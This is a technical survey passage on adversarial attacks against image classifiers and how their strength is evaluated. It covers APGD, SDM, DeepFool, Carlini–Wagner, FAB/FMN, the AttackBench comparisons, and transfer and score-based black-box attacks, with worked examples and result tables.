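The usual 32-bit number format cannot represent a number as small as 10⁻⁸⁷, so in the last row the computer rounds the probability to zero and the whole cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still use a very small gradient, but zero has no sign and the attack stops changing the image.

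Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated a simple case of gradient masking on a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. The cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every input value, so PGD was ineffective. When they divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000 and ran PGD again, the measured robust accuracy fell sharply.

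The margin loss does not use the softmax, so ordinary rescaling of the logits does not break it, but Croce and Hein point out that an extreme factor could in principle do so. They proposed the DLR loss to remove this dependence on scale. It is a ratio, so any factor common to all the logits cancels from the numerator and denominator, and adding a constant to all the logits has no effect either.

They also defined a version that aims at a chosen wrong class t:

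(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator is different because the original would make the loss constant in some cases. If y were the first-ranked class and t the third, the original denominator would equal z_y − z_t, and the loss would stay at −1 however the logits changed.

Targeting each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn gave a lower robust accuracy than five untargeted runs in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For one network, robust accuracy was 48.4% with the untargeted runs and 35.9% with the targeted ones. The comparison somewhat favours targeting because nine runs take more computation than five. On MNIST, the untargeted runs were usually better.

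Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already found cross-entropy to be the worst of seven objectives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds, and the best objective produced adversarial examples about three times as good as cross-entropy did. The attack uses a constant to weight the loss against the size of the change. The cross-entropy gradient averaged about a millionth near the original image and a half near the adversarial one, so no single constant suited the whole search. PGD has no such constant, so their result does not carry over to it directly.

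Reducing rounding errors in the gradient can restore much of cross-entropy's performance. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes a variant of the loss, T-MIFPE, that does this. On one CIFAR-10 network, T-MIFPE gave a robust accuracy of 65.95%, compared with 65.87% for AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks.

### APGD: choosing the step size automatically

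PGD's results depend on a step size the tester must choose, and the best choice varies from network to network. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD, or APGD, to adjust the step size during the attack, so the tester sets only the number of steps. APGD begins with long steps to explore the whole permitted region and shortens them when progress slows.

APGD adds momentum to PGD. At each step, it computes where an ordinary PGD step would land, moves the image by 75% of that step plus 25% of its previous move, and projects the result back onto the permitted set. Including part of the previous move steadies the search while the steps are long. The first step size is 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other.

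APGD reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which get closer together as the attack goes on. In a run of 100 steps, they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. In a run of 1,000 steps, they fall at the same fractions of the total, so a longer run also explores for longer.

*Halving.* At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint of a 100-step run, this means fewer than 17 of the 22 steps.
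- The highest loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size was the same at both.

The second condition catches a search that keeps going round in a circle, with many steps uphill but no new record.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Shorter steps search a smaller area, and the area around that image is the most promising one to search.

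Croce and Hein compared APGD with ordinary PGD on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They gave each attack 100 steps and five restarts, and tried PGD with and without momentum at three step sizes. The table shows average robust accuracy under APGD and under the version of PGD that was most often the strongest. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
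|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by more than four points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by one or two. The margin and DLR losses gave similar averages, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than five points better.

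APGD also beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where PGD did best with steps of 2ε. Croce and Hein compare PGD with steps this large to an informed random search.

There is less agreement on how many steps APGD needs. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts the number from 100 to 40, on the grounds that vulnerable images are usually misclassified early and extra steps rarely succeed on the others. Liu and colleagues found that APGD's success rate levelled off only after about 500 steps across all restarts. A shorter run may be enough to compare networks whose robust accuracy differs by several points, but it gives a looser upper bound on each network's robust accuracy.

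### SDM: raising the gap in stages

Liu and colleagues designed Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) to avoid results like version A. Its goal is to maximise P_τ − P_y, the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class. They argue that raising this gap directly tends to trap the search at a local maximum, because the changes that lower P_y fastest and those that raise P_τ fastest only partly overlap.

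SDM therefore divides its steps into stages. The first stage only lowers P_y. In later stages, as long as the network still classifies the image correctly, the loss is in effect

(P_τ − P_y) / (P_τ − P₍ₙ₎)

where P₍ₙ₎ is the n-th largest probability and n is the number of the stage. The numerator is negative, so the loss rises when the gap closes and also when P₍ₙ₎ falls. In version A, the third-largest probability is 9.8%, and the loss in stage three is −0.96. If that probability fell to 5% and the top two stayed the same, the loss would rise to −0.66. The later stages thus push down the minor classes one after another, to free probability for the strongest rival.

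Each stage starts from the image the previous stage produced, and the cycle repeats after the last stage. A 500-step run has four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps per stage.

In the main comparison, SDM and PGD each took 500 steps, and APGD took 50 steps from each of ten starts. The table shows the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-34 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with one row for each of four ways of training the network on adversarial examples.

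| Training method | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.55% | 56.28% | 57.28% | 58.79% |
| MART | 48.47% | 53.70% | 49.37% | 54.43% |
| HAT | 46.91% | 50.63% | 47.66% | 52.92% |
| LOAT | 45.10% | 49.28% | 45.96% | 51.04% |

SDM's average lead over APGD here is 4.2 points. Across two convolutional networks and three datasets, it ranged from 3.9 to 4.6 points. But the lead was only 1.5 points on the network with standard training, and on the other three the Carlini–Wagner attack also beat APGD by three to four points. APGD's results stay within a point of PGD's, which raises cross-entropy, so much of SDM's lead probably comes from its loss function and would shrink if APGD used a better loss.

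*Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, supports this reading. It gave every attack 1,000 steps, and SDM beat two variants of APGD by an average of 2.80 and 1.57 points.

SDM's lead over APGD is also smaller in some other settings. On ImageNet, with 100 steps and a limit of 8/255, SDM raised the error rate of ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, from 22.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.2% for APGD. On CIFAR-10, APGD was slightly ahead at limits of 16/255 and above, where both attacks caused more than 92% of the images to be misclassified.

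An SDM step takes about as much computation as an APGD step, with one forward and one backward pass in each. Liu and colleagues measured average running times 7% longer than APGD's on CIFAR-10 and 8% longer on ImageNet. They also report a large advantage for SDM when very few steps are allowed, but their set-up put APGD at a disadvantage by dividing its steps among five restarts. With ten steps in total, each run had only two, too few for APGD's checkpoints to help.

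SDM has more settings than APGD, and Liu and colleagues tuned them on some of the networks they also used in the main comparison. This probably had little effect on the results, because the combinations they tried at 20 and 50 steps differed by only a fraction of a point. SDM's reliance on probabilities may matter more. The gradient of P_y contains the factor P_y(1 − P_y), so very large logits should make it vanish, as they do with the gradient of cross-entropy. Robustly trained networks seldom have such extreme logits, but a tester facing an unfamiliar defence would be wise to run an attack with the DLR loss as well.

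### Comparing attacks at equal cost

The number of steps is a fair measure of an attack's computation only if every step takes the same amount of work. Scionis and colleagues count each forward pass and each backward pass as one query. By that count, 500 steps of PGD, APGD or SDM use about 1,000 queries per image. An attack that uses only the network's outputs could make 1,000 guesses with the same number of queries.

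*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack called GRS and compares it with a sparse version of AutoAttack. Each attack may change only a fixed number of pixels (an ℓ0 limit) and has a budget of 10,000 iterations or queries. Over 13 CIFAR-10 settings, GRS alone succeeded on 455 images, and sparse AutoAttack alone succeeded on 263. On four robust ImageNet networks, the counts were 90 and 60.

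The CIFAR-10 result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the net gain of 192 images is small given that each setting used 1,000 or 2,000 images. The budgets may also be slightly unequal, because an iteration that computes a gradient requires a backward pass, unlike a plain query.

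## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

An attack with a fixed perturbation limit gives a yes-or-no result for each image. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so its result is a distance. For an image x with true class y, the problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

where C gives the predicted class and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in the chosen norm. The true-or-false condition C(x + δ) ≠ y again has no useful gradient, and the attack also has to balance two aims, since a larger change makes an error easier to cause.

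### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a linear classifier with two classes, whose score f(x) = w·x + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. The shortest ℓ2 route to the boundary, where the score is zero, runs at right angles to it:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

The length of this change is |f(x)|/‖w‖. If w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 2, the change is (−0.24, −0.32) and its length is 0.4.

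The boundaries of a neural network are curved, so DeepFool repeats the calculation with a new linear approximation each time:

1. Compute every class's logit and its gradient at the current image.
2. For each other class, take the gap between its logit and the original class's, and divide it by the ℓ2 length of the difference between their gradients. This estimates the distance to the boundary with that class.
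3. Move straight to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the predicted class changes.
5. Enlarge the total change by 2%, because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary.

The runner-up class does not always have the nearest boundary. A class whose score trails by 1 with a gradient difference of length 2 is 0.5 away, while one that trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 10 is 0.2 away. For the ℓ∞ norm, step 2 divides by the sum of the absolute gradient differences, and step 3 moves every pixel value by the same amount.

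DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. On one CIFAR-10 network, its changes averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length and took 1.1 seconds each. The method of Szegedy and colleagues produced changes of 2.4% and took over 50 seconds. FGSM's changes averaged 12%, partly because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same ε for every image, the smallest that caused 90% errors, so many images were changed more than necessary.

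DeepFool stops at the first misclassification it finds and does not then move closer to the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss the smallest perturbation.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner replaced the true-or-false condition with a penalty. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

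‖δ‖² + c · max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, 0)

The penalty is the amount by which the target class's logit falls below the highest other logit, and it is zero once the target's logit is the highest. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance.

Suppose the target class trails by 1, and moving a distance d in the best direction reduces this gap to 1 − 2d. Until the gap closes, the attack minimises d² + c(1 − 2d), which is lowest at d = c. With c = 0.1, the attack stops at a distance of 0.1, where the target still trails by 0.8. The attack reaches the boundary, at a distance of 0.5, only if c is at least 0.5.

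In this example, any larger c gives the same answer. On a real network, a large c makes gradient descent move quickly towards the target class while the distance term has little effect, so it can cross the boundary farther from the original image than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the changes were larger.

The best value of c differs between images, so Carlini and Wagner used a binary search:

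1. Run gradient descent with a trial value of c.
2. If the result reaches the target class, try a smaller c next. If it does not, try a larger one.
3. Repeat for 20 values of c, with 10,000 iterations for each.

In 70% of cases, the smallest c that succeeded gave a distance within 5% of the best distance for any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library, also keeps the closest successful image from all the runs, so a worse result later in the search doesn't replace it.

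Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them can trap the search, because a value pushed far outside the range no longer has a gradient to bring it back. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each altered value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in the valid range for every w, and searched over w. They then rounded the values to the 256 levels of an image file. Rounding can undo a very small change, so where necessary they adjusted one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again.

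The distance depends heavily on the target class. On MNIST, it averaged 1.94 for the easiest wrong class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. Only the distance to the easiest class corresponds to ordinary robust accuracy, which counts any misclassification.

The attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But it requires a lot of computation. Twenty runs of 10,000 iterations take about 400,000 queries per image and target, counting forward and backward passes separately.

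### FAB and FMN

Later attacks avoid the repeated runs by adjusting the distance as they go. Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) extends the idea behind DeepFool:

1. Approximate the network as linear at the current image and find the nearest estimated boundary.
2. Find the point on that boundary closest to the current image, and the point closest to the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, slightly past the boundary. The second point pulls the search back towards the original.
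4. If the network misclassifies the new image, record it if it is the closest so far, then move part of the way back towards the original.
5. Repeat, and finish by searching for a closer error on the line between the original and the best image found.

Like PGD, the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) follows each gradient step with a projection, but it changes the perturbation limit during the run. It first estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the loss and its gradient. After each success, it lowers the limit to just below the smallest successful distance, and after each failure it raises the limit slightly. With adjustments of 5%, a success at 8/255 would lower the limit to 7.6/255, and a failure at 7.6/255 would then raise it to 7.98/255. The adjustments shrink over the run, so the limit settles near the distance to the boundary.

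Scionis and colleagues applied this rule to APGD, the fixed-limit attack that chooses its own step size, and called the result APGD_min.

Four other attacks often appear in comparisons:

- DDN, for the ℓ2 norm, uses the gradient only to choose the direction of the change, and sets its length separately according to whether the last attempt succeeded.
- ALMA replaces the Carlini–Wagner constant with a penalty weight that it updates for each image during a single run.
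- PDPGD optimises the penalty weight alongside the change itself, and has a separate step for shrinking the norm that also works for ℓ0 and ℓ1.
- σ-zero, for the ℓ0 norm, replaces the count of altered values with a smooth approximation that has a gradient, and resets very small changes to zero.

### From distances to a robustness curve

A single run of a minimum-norm attack estimates robust accuracy at every perturbation limit ε. If d(x) is the size of the smallest successful perturbation found for image x, the estimate at ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε. Images that the network already misclassifies have d(x) = 0. Plotting the estimate against ε gives the robustness curve.

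Like any result from an attack, the whole curve is an upper estimate. More searching can reduce some of the distances, which lowers the curve at some limits but never raises it.

Many papers summarise the distances by their mean or median, which can mislead when an attack sometimes fails. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests with the hardest target, the best version of their attack had a mean distance of 6.03. Another version had a mean of 2.93, but it succeeded on only 18% of the images, and the mean left out the rest. On a robustness curve, images without a successful attack count as robust at every limit.

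### An index of attack strength

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025), in *AttackBench*, compared attacks by the area under their robustness curves. They first combined all the attacks, taking the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. They then measured how close each attack came to this best-known curve:

index = (a·ε₀ − A) / (a·ε₀ − A*)

Here a is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the limit at which the best-known curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the best-known curve, up to ε₀. An index of 1 means the attack matched the best-known distance on every image, and 0 means it found no adversarial example within ε₀.

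In this example, the network classifies all four images correctly, so clean accuracy is 1. One attack finds distances of 2, 4, 6 and 10, in units of 1/255, and the smallest known distances are 2, 3, 6 and 8.

| Range of limits | Robust accuracy under the attack | Best-known curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 to 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 to 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 to 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 to 8 | 25% | 25% |
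| **Area up to 8** | **5** | **4.75** |

The index is (8 − 5)/(8 − 4.75) = 3/3.25, or about 0.92. It is below 1 only because the attack needed a change of 4 instead of 3 on the second image. The attack also needed 10 instead of 8 on the fourth image, but this doesn't lower the index because the area stops at 8. The index would be the same if the attack had failed on that image, so it is a poor measure of performance on the hardest images.

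### The AttackBench comparison

Papers that introduce new attacks often compare them with older ones under unequal conditions, such as different numbers of queries. Cinà and colleagues gave every attack at most 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward and backward passes. They tested 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, using 102 versions of the attacks from six software libraries and the original code. Both the paper and the AttackBench website report 815 experiments, but the runs listed in the paper add up to 650.

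Cinà and colleagues explain in their extended version that they enclosed the network in a program to enforce the limit without rewriting each attack. The program counted the queries and saved the best adversarial example. Once an attack had used up its queries, the program returned only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack could finish running but make no more progress.

Fixed-limit attacks needed a search to find the smallest limit at which they worked. For ℓ∞, the search started at 1/255, doubling the limit after a failure and halving it after a success. Once it had found one limit that failed and one that worked, it used binary search between them. The ten runs in each search shared the 2,000 queries, so each run had about 200.

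The table shows the highest index values, averaged over the networks for each dataset. "Targeted APGD" aims at several wrong classes in turn.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD 90.9% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted APGD 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5% | targeted APGD 99.2%, PDPGD and FMN 98.2% |

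APGD was among the best attacks in three of the four norms, even though it split its queries among ten perturbation limits. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale or project the gradient, so its size does not determine the step length. The top-ranked ones also change their step size during the run.

An attack's average can hide a complete failure on one network. These are the ℓ2 results on the five CIFAR-10 networks, using one version of each attack:

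| Network | DDN | APGD | FMN | Carlini–Wagner | FAB | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 96.9% | 67.2% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 81.1% | 85.2% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 57.6% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 97.9% | 96.6% | 93.7% | 81.3% | 97.4% | 27.1% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 83.2% | 92.8% | 81.2% | 79.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
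| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.6% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 50.0% |

FAB was competitive on four of the networks but almost useless on the one with obscured gradients. FAB and DeepFool both use the local gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, which probably explains why both failed on that network. The Carlini–Wagner attack was limited to 2,000 queries, about half a percent of what its original settings require, so its results show only how it performs under that limit.

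Some of the low scores in the extended version do not fit the definition of the index. One library's version of APGD made a single forward pass on the undefended network and failed on every image the network had classified correctly. Its index should be zero, but the table gives 66.2%. The leading attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so this problem is unlikely to affect the top of the ranking.

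### Different code for the same attack

The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code had an index of 90.9%, compared with about 26% for the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The Toolbox version started from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller limits. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack also wasted queries by computing the gradients of two logits separately instead of computing the gradient of their difference in a single backward pass.

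On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD had an index of 97.0% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib used the DLR loss and the original code used cross-entropy. This difference in loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the original code scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10.

Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors and describe three of them:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, crashes if it cannot find such a starting point for every image.
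- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library fails on a batch of images if one of the labels equals the number of classes.
- The ℓ0 version of FMN in the Foolbox library crashes during its projection step.

A tester will notice a crash. An unsuitable default setting is more dangerous, because the attack runs normally and makes the network look robust.

### Combining attacks within a query budget

No attack in AttackBench had an index of 100%, so a combination could do better than any single attack. Scionis and colleagues built combinations from seven minimum-norm attacks, including APGD_min, for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, with random restarts and targeted runs as options.

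A greedy algorithm selects each combination. It starts with no attacks and, at each step, gives one attack more queries, up to 1,000 per run. It picks the option that raises the average index most per extra query, and it stops when the budget runs out or no option raises the index. At 4,000 queries, the ℓ∞ combination gives 800 to FMN, 800 to APGD_min with cross-entropy and 2,400 to APGD_min with the DLR loss. Each larger combination contains the smaller ones, so a tester can begin with 4,000 queries and add more later.

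Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defended networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They used 17 of the networks to choose the combinations and kept 13 for the final comparison with AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses for its rankings. The table gives the results on those 13 networks at 12,000 queries.

| Norm | Networks where the combination's index matched or beat AutoAttack's | Networks where its robust accuracy at the standard limit was as low or lower | Average difference in robust accuracy |
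|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The clearest gain was under ℓ2. Even with 4,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard limit on all 13 networks. AutoAttack left one ImageNet network with 20.3% robust accuracy, while the combination left it with 16.8% using 4,000 queries and 15.5% using 12,000.

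At the standard ℓ∞ limits, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and it used at most about 6,700 queries per image on these networks. Someone who needs only the ℓ∞ result at a standard limit has little reason to switch to the combinations. They are more useful for finding the whole curve, which AutoAttack can only approximate by running again at each new limit.

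The index comparison may slightly favour the combinations. Scionis and colleagues measured AutoAttack at ten limits per network and joined the results with straight lines, which overstate robust accuracy wherever the true curve is below them. They also built the best-known curve from their own set of attacks, without AutoAttack's results. Under ℓ∞, the two methods often differed by only a few tenths of a point, so these choices could affect the comparison.

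### Rankings that change with the limit

One network can be more robust than another at small perturbation limits and less robust at large ones. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 limits, 17 of them moved by at least five places across those limits. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places.

Some changes in rank are inevitable, because a limit of zero ranks the networks by clean accuracy. Small differences can also change the order when many networks have similar scores, and the standard error on 1,000 images can be as large as 1.6 points. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose curves crossed above the standard limit, so the standard ℓ∞ ranking is a better guide to larger perturbations than the total change in rank suggests.

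Scionis and colleagues defined a defence optimality index to rank networks without choosing a limit. For each image, they take the largest distance found on any of the networks, and treat these distances as those of an ideal network. A network's index is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the ideal network's curve. Each area equals the network's average distance. Suppose that, on two images, network A has distances of 2 and 6, and network B has 4 and 3. The ideal distances are 4 and 6, which average 5. A averages 4 and B averages 3.5, so their indices are 0.8 and 0.7.

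This index gives equal weight to every part of the range, including limits that may not matter for a particular application. It also depends on which networks are compared, since adding a new one can raise the ideal curve and lower the other networks' scores.

Scionis and colleagues suggest using the curves to reject weak defences early. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established network's curve after 12,000, more queries on the new network cannot reverse that result. But this does not prove that the new network is less robust, because the established network's curve is an upper estimate too, which a stronger attack might lower.

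### Robustness in one norm and another

A good result under one norm often did not carry over to the others. The table shows how five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks ranked on the defence optimality index.

| Attacks used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |
| ℓ1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| ℓ2 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| ℓ∞ | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |
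| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2nd | 3rd | 7th | 15th |

Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks took the top 11 places under ℓ∞. These networks also differ in size and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the norm. A closer comparison is between two ResNet-18 networks from the same paper, one trained against ℓ2 attacks and the other against ℓ∞.

| Attacks used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
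|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 50.1% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 23.5% | 24.2% | 56.4% | 70.7% |

The network trained against ℓ2 attacks lost 16 points under ℓ∞ but gained at least 25 under each of the other norms. A ranking based only on ℓ∞ would not show those gains.

Robustness carried over from one norm to another better on ImageNet, where three networks from Singh and colleagues were in the top four under every norm. This is weak evidence that robustness generally carries over between norms on larger images, because there were only ten networks and five of them did much better than the rest under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

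Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that both of their indices depend on which attacks and networks they included. The query budgets also leave out the computation needed to build the combinations, which required running every attack on the reference networks beforehand. All of their attacks need the network's gradients, so the results are unreliable for defences that obscure those gradients or include non-differentiable steps.

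## Attacks that do not use the network's gradients

An attacker who cannot compute a network's gradients can still fool it, and the method depends on what the attacker can see. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example on a different network, whose gradients are available, and tries it on the target network. In a score-based attack, the attacker sends altered images to the target and sees the score it gives each class. In a decision-based attack, the attacker also sends altered images but sees only the predicted label.

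*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) classes both score-based and decision-based attacks as query-based attacks. In this section, a query is one forward pass through the target. Query-based attacks make no backward passes through the target, and query counts usually exclude computation on the attacker's own networks.

### Why examples transfer

Papers on transfer often call the attacker's own network the surrogate. Here it is the source network.

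If an attacker moves an image a distance ε along the source network's gradient, the target's loss rises, to a first approximation, by ε‖g‖cos θ, where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/388 with g. If the source's gradient has a cosine of only 0.05, moving along it raises the target's loss about 19 times as much as moving the same distance in a random direction, so two networks can share many adversarial examples even if their gradients are quite different.

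Researchers agree less on why the gradients align. One theory is that networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. Another is that they learn the same faint patterns, which predict the label in the training data but mean nothing to a human. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) list ten such theories and object that the supporting experiments mostly used simple attacks, large perturbation limits or undefended targets.

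Similar architecture does not reliably explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Zheng and colleagues found that examples transferred well between variants of the same design, but also between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer that uses attention instead of convolution.

### Making examples transfer better

The basic iterative method is a poor transfer attack because it fits the source network too closely. Three kinds of change help.

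*Momentum.* MI-FGSM keeps a running total of past gradients and moves each pixel value according to the sign of the total:

g_{t+1} = μg_t + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁

Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm gives every step's gradient equal weight, and μ sets how quickly earlier gradients lose influence. If μ is 1 and a pixel's scaled gradients are 3, 2 and −1, the total is 4, so the third step still raises the pixel's value, whereas the basic method would lower it. VMI-FGSM also corrects each gradient using the average gradient at nearby points.

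DIM varies the input by randomly resizing and padding the image before computing each gradient, so the change has to work on more than one version of the image. TIM smooths the gradient to approximate the average gradient over shifted copies of the image, and Admix blends a small amount of an image from another class into the input.

An attacker can average the probabilities, logits or losses of several source networks and attack the average. A change to the image that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of any single network.

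In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than 100 transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows the share of images misclassified when ResNet-50 was the source model. The iterative attacks took ten steps each.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 |
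|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 48.2% | 32.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% | 17.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 57.3% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 57.1% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.7% |

The basic iterative method was much more successful than FGSM on the source network but less successful on all three others. OPS, the most successful attack, combines random changes to the image with many transformations, so ten steps of OPS take far more computation than ten steps of MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues ask that future papers report the amount of computation used.

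Using four convolutional source networks instead of one raised MI-FGSM's average success on four transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. Wang and colleagues name four methods that adapt the weight of each source or adjust its gradients. Only one of them had a higher overall average than plain averaging, by 67.1% to 66.8%, which hardly supports their conclusion that such methods are better.

The usual baselines for a new transfer attack are MI-FGSM, DIM, TIM and Admix, but a weak baseline can make the new attack look better than it is. Wang and colleagues found that several later gradient-based attacks, such as AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, did worse than the older VMI-FGSM. Some papers on input variation compared their attacks only with methods that do not vary the input.

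### How the source network biases the result

Adversarial examples transfer best between networks trained in the same way. Djilani and colleagues attacked five targets (one standard, one moderately robust and three highly robust), using an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and source networks with either standard or adversarial training. The table shows the results of two of their attacks against two of these targets. GHOST attacks many random variants of one source network. BASES uses several source networks and adjusts how much weight each one gets according to the target's scores.

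| Target | Source networks | GHOST | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | standard | 49.36% | 81.08% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | robust | 17.95% | 17.94% |
| Robust Swin-L | standard | 0.53% | 1.26% |
| Robust Swin-L | robust | 8.16% | 12.55% |

A tester who used only standard sources would find the robust network almost immune to BASES and miss about 90% of the errors that robust sources expose. Djilani and colleagues also compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that the robust targets' gradients were closer to those of robust sources than to those of standard sources, even when the architectures were very different.

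Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report that adversarially trained networks produce more transferable examples than standard networks do. This conflicts with the results above for the standard target. The strength of the source's training may matter. Djilani and colleagues used only very robust sources, and they note that earlier work on mildly robust ones had different findings. Until someone settles the question, a tester should try both kinds of source.

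Many tests also give the attacker a hidden advantage. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) criticises the popular evaluation method for an assumption that violates the black-box setting. For example, BlackboxBench compares architectures with the training data held fixed, so the source and target models have learned from the same distribution of images. An attacker who has to guess what the target was trained on may do worse.

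### Estimating the gradient from scores

With access to scores, an attacker can estimate the target's own gradient by finite differences. For pixel value i, the estimate is

(L(x + h e_i) − L(x − h e_i)) / 2h

where e_i is a change to that value alone and h is a small number. This takes two queries per value, so one full gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image takes 301,056 queries, compared with one forward and one backward pass for a white-box attacker.

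Most attacks of this kind instead measure the slope along k random directions and add up the directions, each weighted by its slope. With 50 directions, this takes 100 queries and gives only a rough estimate of the gradient. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(k/n), or 0.018 here, where n is the number of pixel values. Some attacks reduce n by changing whole blocks of pixels together, which gives a better estimate for the same number of queries.

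### Square Attack

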